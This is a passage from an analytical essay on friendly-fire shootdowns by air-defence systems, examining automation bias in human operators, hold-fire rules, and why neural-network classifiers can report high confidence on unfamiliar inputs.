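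The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. According to the investigators, the unit's procedures did not allow it to fire without a response. The operator fired anyway, and fired a second missile about half a minute later. An obvious weakness of this account is that an Iranian state body was investigating Iran's own armed forces. A Canadian government team concluded later in 2021 that Iran's report did not explain much of what went wrong, though the team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated.

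If the finding about the misalignment is right, the radar was precise but wrong. A misaligned radar can track an aircraft smoothly, with little noise and no missing data, so neither the software nor the operator has a reason to doubt it. More readings from the same radar would have shown the same false heading, and a better classifier would have used that heading too unless it relied on other evidence.

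Checking the tracks of other aircraft could have exposed the error, because the misalignment would have turned every track by about the same angle. A scheduled flight leaving the airport on a known route would have appeared to be flying in a different direction. The operator had only seconds to decide about Flight 752, but the unit could have checked its alignment against earlier traffic.

The procedure was also a kind of hold-fire rule, and quite a good one. It barred the operator from firing without permission, however confident the operator or the system was, so it correctly prohibited firing on this aircraft despite the false heading. It failed because the operator was physically able to ignore it.

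### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

American forces lost more jets to apparent friendly fire during the war with Iran in 2026, but there is much less public evidence about these cases.

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command announced that day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake, but did not say whether the missiles came from the ground or from aircraft. People familiar with the matter then told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Central Command declined to comment during the investigation.

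A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to a heat-seeking missile fired from behind. This fits the suspicion about a Kuwaiti jet but does not confirm it. It was unclear whether the American aircraft had their IFF switched on. The former pilot argued that a missing IFF reply would not have justified the shots anyway, because a pilot who gets none should then identify the aircraft by sight.

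On 4 December a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered the pilot. Two days later Central Command issued a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes the assessment as the military's first public explanation. The command said that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats and that a full investigation was continuing.

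The statement did not identify the other aircraft or explain what "incorrect targeting" involved. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) describes the F-16 as shot down, but Political Wire's *Downed F-16 Fighter Jet 'Incorrectly Targeted' by Own Side* (2026), quoting Agence France-Presse, notes that Central Command did not say whether a weapon had hit the jet.

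Neither Central Command nor the reporters covering these two incidents attributed them to automated classification. Some automation was probably present, because modern fighters use computers to process radar and IFF data, but its presence does not show that it caused either incident. Citing either one as an example of AI killing or nearly killing friendly pilots would be speculation.

### Sorting the cases

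It is more useful to sort the cases by the information the crew and the system had at the moment of firing than by root cause, because a hold-fire rule can use only that information. Sorting by root cause would group the Tornado with the Super Hornet, since a working IFF system would have saved the first and probably the second, even though one crew saw a firm missile label and the other saw "unknown".

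| Case | What the equipment showed | Where the false certainty came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A firm missile label | Machine |
| F/A-18 near Karbala, 2003 | A firm missile label | Machine, or a shared faulty input if the track was a phantom |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | "Unknown" | Crew |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A steady climb and a civilian code | Crew |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A false heading | Shared faulty input |
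| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The Tornado could arguably go with Flight 752, since its dead transponder misled both the software and the crew. It is in the machine group because the transponder produced no false data, and the software treated the lack of a signal as grounds for a firm label.

The argument against hold-fire rules fits the Tornado shootdown best, because the software reported no uncertainty. On Gettysburg, a ban on engaging "unknown" tracks would have applied, but whether it saved the jet would have depended on whether the crew could overrule it. For Iran Air 655, a rule based on the computer's uncertainty would have been irrelevant, because the crew acted on beliefs that contradicted the computer's data.

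Flight 752 is the hardest case for remedies that rely on more careful judgment. A cautious operator and a well-calibrated classifier could both have reached the same wrong conclusion from that track, because its heading was false. They would have needed evidence independent of the misaligned system, such as the airport's departure schedule or a working line to the coordination centre.

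## Why the human operator often adds no independent doubt

Referring a track to a human prevents a wrong shot only if the human sometimes disagrees with the machine. In 2003, Patriot operators could have stopped both launches at friendly jets, but they believed the system when it labeled the jets as missiles. Later inquiries put much of the blame on the Army, which had taught crews to trust the system. Experiments suggest that Army training isn't the only cause, because many people follow a machine's wrong advice even after being warned that it makes mistakes.

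### What the inquiries found about trust

The RAF board, as summarised by the Ministry of Defence, and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained operators to trust Patriot. This trust makes sense in a heavy missile attack, because a crew that stops to question each of twenty incoming missiles will be too late to intercept most of them.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, write that Vane was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and their apparent failure to take in what was on their displays. Hawley's team spent months reading documents, interviewing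 people who knew Patriot and watching crews train.

Hawley describes the team's findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Engineers had automated every function they could and left the crew to override the system when it was wrong, which people find hard to do well. The crews had relied on the automation more than its accuracy justified. The team was careful not to blame the crews too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised both developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

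Hawley and colleagues describe the operator's job as a catch-22. An army installs automation because it expects the machine to do better than a person, and then relies on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. To notice an error, the operator has to have information the machine lacks, or understand its weak points well enough to recognise a case it handles badly.

Hawley claims that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automated in practice, because if an operator approves every engagement that the computer recommends, semi-automatic mode differs from automatic mode only by a short delay. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined this requirement and that developers treat little more than a "warm body" at the console as meeting it. He and his colleagues propose a stricter meaning, under which a decision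 to shoot or not to shoot has to come from conscious problem-solving, which would rule out pressing the button because the screen shows the label "missile".

The Gettysburg investigation also found over-reliance on technology, according to Breaking Defense, but of a different kind. The crew seem to have trusted the equipment to show them every friendly aircraft, though they had no wrong missile label to defer to.

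These findings come from people who knew the systems well, but no published account includes measurements of how often crews overruled wrong labels.

### Deference, inattention and lack of time

An operator with enough time and data to stop a wrong shot can still fail to stop it because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. This bias produces errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no prompt. The Patriot crews made errors of commission. Gettysburg's crew came closer to an error of omission, since the equipment failed to alert them to friendly aircraft.

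Loss of vigilance is a separate problem. People find it hard to watch a screen closely for hours when nothing unusual happens, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect them to. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado did notice the missile symbol when it appeared. But crews tend to lose context during quiet hours, such as which friendly aircraft are out and where a track was ten minutes ago. When a symbol then appears, they have little besides its label to judge it by. Hawley adds that operators who have been monitoring a system, rather than controlling it, are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to step in.

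Even an alert and sceptical operator can run out of time. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator needs 15 seconds to take in the symbol, 10 to repeat the IFF query and 45 to reach battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery. That takes 70 seconds in total, so any missile would have to be launched before headquarters could answer.

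These problems need different remedies. Training about automation bias won't make the radio link faster, and more time to decide won't help an operator who doesn't intend to check. The shootdowns are poor evidence about which problem matters most because several were usually present at once, but experiments can separate them better.

### Following a wrong prompt

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. They had 80 students do a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map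 were always right.

In the experiment Skitka reports in *Automation*, written for NASA, the aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the error rates as 41% and 3%.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the students could have caught by glancing at the gauges or map. They followed an average of 3.92, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

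The participants followed the aid even though they did not think it infallible. Afterwards, they estimated that about 82% of its instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94%. So people can doubt a machine in general and still follow its instructions in a particular case. A training programme that only tells crews that the system sometimes makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

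A follow-up experiment tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person did not change the number of errors. Neither did telling students that they must verify each instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to the display. Explaining automation bias and the errors it causes cut the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not change how many events they missed.

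Students playing a simple computer game have little at stake, but professional pilots did something similar in a flight simulator. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a warning system falsely reported a fire, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators could confirm one. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

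*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, found a similar gap between judgment and action. In cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees still changed the treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. An air-defence operator might likewise suspect that a track is a friendly jet and approve the shot anyway.

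In the student experiments, those with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. An air force that looked only at overall performance would buy the aid, and might not notice that its operators had become much worse at handling the cases where the aid fails.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In a task closer to air defence, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they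 described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at about 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

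However, switching is not always a mistake, because someone who can barely do the task has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, only slightly above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%. The gap remained after the researchers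 adjusted for practice scores.

This is the best evidence in the group that military people can resist a wrong label, though the cadets were volunteers from one course looking at pictures in a survey. They also had the advantage of examining the aircraft and committing to an answer before hearing from the AI, whereas a Patriot operator sees the label first. Other research suggests this order matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were surer of their first judgment were less likely to adopt conflicting AI advice, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point on the confidence scale.

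The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source of advice was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible, but it would make them more likely to follow a generally reliable system when it makes a rare confident error.

### Whether it helps to show the machine's confidence

Patriot's crews saw a symbol without a confidence score. If a score were shown, an operator who used it as intended would check uncertain cases more carefully and confident ones less. Confident errors have high scores by definition, so they would be among the cases checked less.

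*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who could see an AI's confidence followed its advice more often when the score was high than when it was low, but made no better decisions overall. The users had trouble with the same cases as the AI, so they could not do much better when a low score prompted them to think for themselves.

A high confidence score can also make people surer of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, and the kind of explanation they saw made no difference. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence drifted towards the AI's, which worsened calibration for people who were already overconfident but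 less confident than the AI. If the same thing happens in a battery, an operator who tells the commander "I'm fairly sure it's a missile" may be partly repeating the machine's confidence.

The most encouraging result comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). The researchers showed 200 people an AI's answers with confidence scores, asked them to judge whether each answer was right, and told them after each judgment whether it was. The group given an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and still accepted 92% of the right ones.

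This shows that people can learn to discount an overconfident machine, but the conditions suited learning. The AI was wrong half the time, so each person saw about 25 mistakes. Its wrong answers also tended to score much lower than its right ones, typically around 50% against 88%, so people only had to learn to demand a higher score. If wrong answers had scored 88% too, no amount of practice with the scores would have helped. When the researchers reversed the scores, high confidence meant a probable mistake. People could learn this pattern too, but 44% of participants had not adapted well by the end.

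A Patriot crew in 2003 had none of these advantages. It saw few engagements, and every missile label looked equally firm.

Some studies find that confidence scores help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the AI showed its confidence. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, however, the AI's confidence did little to predict whether people changed their answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants became less accurate when they saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the AI, but their accuracy recovered when they also saw its diagnosis and percentage confidence. Because the diagnosis and percentage appeared together, it is hard to tell how much the percentage contributed. Scores are probably worth displaying because they can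 help with errors the AI makes with low confidence, but they offer little protection against confident errors.

### What a dependent check is worth

A designer might argue that two imperfect checks are enough if each catches most errors. The chance that a battery engages a friendly aircraft is

$$P(\text{engaged}) = P(\text{wrong label}) \times P(\text{no veto} \mid \text{wrong label})$$

Suppose a machine confidently mislabels 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000, and operators veto 90% of these errors. The battery then engages 1 friendly aircraft in 100,000. But this result holds only if the 90% was measured when operators saw a firm, wrong label. If it was measured in exercises where operators identified aircraft on their own, it may be far too high. If a firm label cuts the veto rate to 10%, the battery engages 9 friendly aircraft in 100,000, compared with 10 if there were no operator.

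The veto rate can drop even without automation bias, because a jet that descends like a missile and doesn't answer IFF may also fool an operator who has never seen the machine's label. Suppose operators working without labels recognise 90% of all friendly aircraft but only 40% of those that fool the machine.

| Operator's response to wrong labels | Share vetoed | Friends engaged per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
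| No operator | 0% | 10 |
| Defers to the firm label | 10% | 9 |
| Makes up their own mind, but from the same misleading evidence | 40% | 6 |
| Has separate evidence and uses it | 90% | 1 |

All these figures are invented, and the experiments suggest only how widely the veto rate might vary. Skitka's students rejected about 35% of wrong instructions and the West Point cadets rejected about 92% of wrong advice, but neither group was defending itself against missiles.

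Dependence can also cancel out improvements to the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an older system mislabels 1 friend in 1,000 and its wary crews veto 90% of those errors, so they engage 10 friends in 100,000. Engineers then make the system ten times as accurate, but crews come to rely on it and veto only 10% of its errors. They now engage 9 friends in 100,000, almost as many as before.

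### When operators catch the error

Operators do catch errors. In 2003, two Patriot crews held fire on targets that the system had wrongly labeled as missiles. Unlike the crews that fired, one had more time and the other had just learned that the system's labels could be deadly.

Medical studies suggest that experience helps too, but the size of the benefit varies between them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

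*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers more than experts. The false findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the most experienced readers gave that rating to 63% of scans with or without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it does show that deference to a machine is not inevitable.

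Operators often add no independent doubt, but it would be too strong to say they never do. They can stop a confident error if they have separate evidence, enough time to use it and some experience of the machine being wrong.

### The cost of too little trust

An operator who distrusts the labels too much lets missiles through. Take the earlier example, in which a classifier flagged 4 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles. An operator who vetoes 90% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones lets the battery fire at an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft and 9 missiles. A sceptical operator who vetoes half of all flags does worse on both counts, letting it fire at an average of 2 friendly aircraft and 5 missiles. The outcome depends on how well the operator can tell right labels from wrong ones, and general warnings not to trust the machine may not improve that.

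*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors examining the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts were especially reluctant to follow the AI, so experience that protects against wrong labels can also lead people to reject correct ones. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes shootdown as a case of too little trust in a machine, because the crew rejected correct data.

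Their own experiment is less useful on this point. They report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure probably overstates distrust. The analysis uses 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

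After the F/A-18 shootdown, according to Hawley, the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so in his view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### What changed in Patriot training

Hawley thinks the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. Instructors added incidents like the two shootdowns to the training and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or refute its labels. The Army also added more oversight of engagement decisions. A new setting called Weapon Safe replaced the risky practice of leaving launchers on standby. It requires an operator's explicit consent before each engagement, but doesn't give the operator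 a reason to withhold consent.

Hawley is much less impressed by the Army's training and staffing, which changed little. By 2017 the Army had not made the training substantially longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley's team had successfully run a demonstration course built on deliberate practice, in which expert instructors replaced rote drills with exercises designed to build skill and judgment. But as he recounts in Armed Forces Journal, Patriot units acquired the training equipment while the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. The Pentagon's head of operational testing also concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

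Li and Steyvers's results suggest why such practice might work, since their participants improved by seeing many mistakes and learning the truth immediately. A simulator can show a crew more wrong labels in a week than the crew would see in a war. But instructors can only include the kinds of mistake they know about or can imagine. Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of later Patriot software, particularly when crews faced unexpected situations they had not trained for.

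## Why learned classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

A learned classifier, like a human crew, can encounter situations that its training did not cover. The usual design does not ensure that its confidence drops when an object is unlike its training examples, so a hold-fire rule may not take effect. Confidence can even rise as objects become less familiar.

### From scores to probabilities

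A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its inputs are measurements, such as an object's speed, height and rate of descent, or the brightness of each pixel in a radar image. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and repeats these steps through several layers. It then produces one score for each class on the designers' list. During training, a program feeds in labelled examples and gradually adjusts the weights so that the right class tends to get the highest score.

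The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Most classifiers convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every number positive, and dividing each result by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose the list contains anti-radiation missiles, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, and a track gets scores of 6, 2 and 0. The probabilities are then 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%.

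Now suppose the track is a friendly jet. The list has no entry for jets, but the three probabilities still have to add up to 1, so the jet gets a missile label with a probability of at least one third. A hold-fire rule would work if the three probabilities were roughly equal, but they may not be. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −4, −8 and −10 give the same 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2% as the earlier scores, which were each ten points higher. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) calls softmax confidence "a relative score over the known label set", so the best fit among the known classes can still be a poor one, as with the two missile descriptions earlier.

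Any sensible designer of an air defence system would add friendly jets to the classifier's list of classes. That helps with jets that resemble the training examples, but the list is still finite. A catch-all class for "other" objects has the same limitation, because the network has to learn it from examples, and developers can only supply the ones they have thought of.

### Beyond the training range

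A small example shows how confidence can grow where there are no data. Suppose a classifier has two classes, missile and aircraft, and a single input $x$, which measures how steeply an object is descending. The scale is such that every training example lies between −1 and 1. After training, the missile score exceeds the aircraft score by $3x$. With two classes, the softmax formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{missile}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3x}}$$

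| $x$ | Training examples nearby? | Reported probability of a missile |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 1 | At the edge | 0.95 |
| 2 | No | 0.998 |
| 3 | No | 0.9999 |

The reported probability reaches 0.95 when $x$ is about 0.98. A battery with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore hold fire on almost every object within the range of the training examples, but could fire on any object that descended more steeply than all of them.

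The classifier may be right that those objects are missiles, but jets may also descend that steeply when they make a combat landing. The training examples can't show whether they do, because none has an $x$ above 1. The formula has no term for how far an object is from the training data, so it gives 0.9999 either way.

Recalibrated classifiers still become overconfident, but at more distant inputs. Halving the score difference lowers the probability at $x = 3$ to 0.989, but it is back to 0.9999 at $x = 6$.

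### The theorem about ReLU networks

Real networks are much more complicated, but many behave the same way far from their training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and that within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each score changes at a constant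 rate, as in the $3x$ example. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit, and softmax turns this gap into a probability that approaches 1.

Stated formally, if no two classes have identical weights within any region, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

where $p_k(\alpha x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ for the input $\alpha x$. However high a designer sets the threshold below 100%, some multiple of $x$ will exceed it. The condition about identical weights is weak, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. "Almost every" leaves out the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly.

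The theorem does not cover all classifiers. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the input's distance to the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from those examples.

The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and a jet has a maximum speed, so the theorem does not directly apply to most sensors. It also does not predict how far an input has to move before confidence becomes high, or which class the classifier will choose.

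Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until an ordinary network's confidence reached 99.9%. The typical multiple was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they forced the enlarged values back into the valid range for images, the networks' confidence still exceeded 95% on over 98% of the images.

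The results were less extreme on more natural images. The digit network's average confidence was 99% on new digits, 82% on letters of the alphabet and 65% on pictures of clothing. Because its confidence fell on unfamiliar images, a threshold would have stopped some of the errors. But it fell less on letters, which look more like digits, and with an average of 82%, many letters could have scored above 95%.

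The researchers then trained networks on noise as well, with equal probabilities for all classes as the correct answer. In the stronger version of this training, average confidence on clothing dropped from 65% to 24%, but on letters it dropped only from 82% to 75%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that is mathematically guaranteed to dominate the known ones far from the training data. These remedies help with strange inputs, such as those a malfunctioning sensor might produce. A friendly jet on a missile-like path is a harder case because it is close to the training data, as a letter is close to a digit.

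### Why training pushes confidence up

Networks become confident partly because of how developers train them. The standard method adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each training example, this is

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 90%, 0.010 when it is 99% and 0.001 when it is 99.9%. It never quite reaches zero, so more confidence in a correct answer always reduces it a little.

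In the earlier example, suppose all the training missiles had a positive $x$ and all the aircraft a negative one. The classifier would already label every example correctly. Doubling the score difference from $3x$ to $6x$ would change no labels, but it would reduce the loss on every example and raise the probability at $x = 1$ from 0.95 to 0.998. Doubling the score difference again would reduce the loss further.

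This formula assigns a high loss to confident mistakes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of only 1%, for example, the loss is 4.6. Training therefore discourages confident errors, but only on the training examples. A large network may eventually classify all of those correctly, and then no mistakes remain to limit its confidence. Objects missing from the training data don't affect the loss.

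One common way to counteract this is label smoothing, which changes the network's training target. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used a version that takes 5% of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With two classes, the target for a missile becomes 97.5% instead of 100%, and a higher prediction increases the loss. This restrains confidence on the training examples, but the score difference can still keep growing for inputs beyond them.

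### Older and newer networks

Overconfidence became a well-known problem after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that calibration had worsened as networks became more accurate. The paper recommended temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a single constant and leaves every predicted label unchanged.

That finding no longer describes all image classifiers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer networks on ImageNet and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, mostly because the confidence was too low. On a more recently collected set of similar photographs, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 2 to 4 points for the newer networks but grew by 2 to 5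 points for the older ones.

This helps hold-fire rules, though less than it appears to. Hekler and colleagues explain that unfamiliar conditions still raised confidence relative to accuracy. The newer networks had started out underconfident, so this change at first brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Recalibration can remove that initial caution. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration gap on familiar photographs to 1.6 points, but when the researchers badly corrupted the images with effects such as blur and fog, another new network, EVA, was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than without it.

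The advantage also depended on the training data. When the researchers adapted the networks to about 10,000 medical photographs of skin and then corrupted the images, the older pattern returned, and calibration got worse as errors increased. They think the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from extensive earlier training on similar images.

Pretraining still helps in specialised fields. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, several of them medical, and found that models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, in both familiar and changed conditions. This is compatible with the skin results, because a model can be better calibrated than others and still deteriorate when conditions change. Military radar and infrared datasets probably resemble the medical ones more than ImageNet, since they are small and unlike the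 photographs used for most pretraining.

### Recognising the field and not the vehicle

A network can also rely on something that accompanies the target, as the earlier classifier relied on colour to tell dogs from cats. A well-documented example comes from radar research. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed picture of the ground by combining echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. For decades, researchers have tested automatic target recognition on MSTAR, a set of SAR images that the US military collected in the 1990s, showing ten military vehicles. More than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and accuracy on it is now close to 99%.

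In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR images after blanking out the middle of each one, where the vehicle was, leaving only a frame of background 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Somehow the ground around each type of vehicle differs enough to identify it. Other researchers found the same weakness in MSTAR as early as 2004.

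Liu and colleagues built a larger collection, also called ATRNet-STAR, partly to avoid this problem. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---:|---:|
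| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, the network did better without the background, because background cues that had helped it in training now misled it. An ordinary test on images from the training scenes would not have revealed this problem, because the network scored higher there with the background than without it.

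Training on more radar data did not fix this. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, matched the ordinary network on complete MSTAR images but beat it by 6 points when the vehicle was missing, so it relied more on the background. It was right only 16.8% of the time in the new ATRNet-STAR scenes.

An air-defence classifier could fail in the same way if developers recorded all its training examples of missiles at a desert test range and all its examples of friendly jets near airfields.

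Shaya also trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types taken with the radar pointed down at both 15 and 60 degrees, and images of ten other types taken only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the network recognised the ten types 9% of the time and labelled them as one of the other 30 types in 89.5% of cases. When the training data included no 60-degree images of any type, it recognised the ten types 22.4% of the time. Adding 60-degree images of the 30 types therefore made the network worse at recognising the ten. Shaya's explanation is that it learned to treat the appearance of a steep-angle image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30.

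This is close to the problem of the returning jet. If missiles are the only steeply descending objects in the training data, the classifier learns to treat a steep descent as evidence of a missile, and adding more missile recordings strengthens that association.

Shaya's results are strong evidence that classifiers mislabel vehicles when conditions change. Shaya calls these errors "confident misidentifications", but the experiments measured only labels and accuracy, so they do not show how confident the wrong labels were. The networks also had to choose one of the 40 types, so they could not have answered "unknown". *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) argues that reliance on unstable cues often leads to overconfident errors, as when a network classifies vehicles by image noise instead of shape. This fits how softmax works.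 A cue that was reliable in training can produce a large difference between the scores, and the difference will be just as large when the cue appears with the wrong vehicle.

### Vehicles and aircraft missing from the training data

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks were less confident about types of object they had not been trained on. They used a US Army collection of infrared images covering 11 military and civilian types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and pick-up trucks. They trained the networks on some of the types and measured their confidence on the rest.

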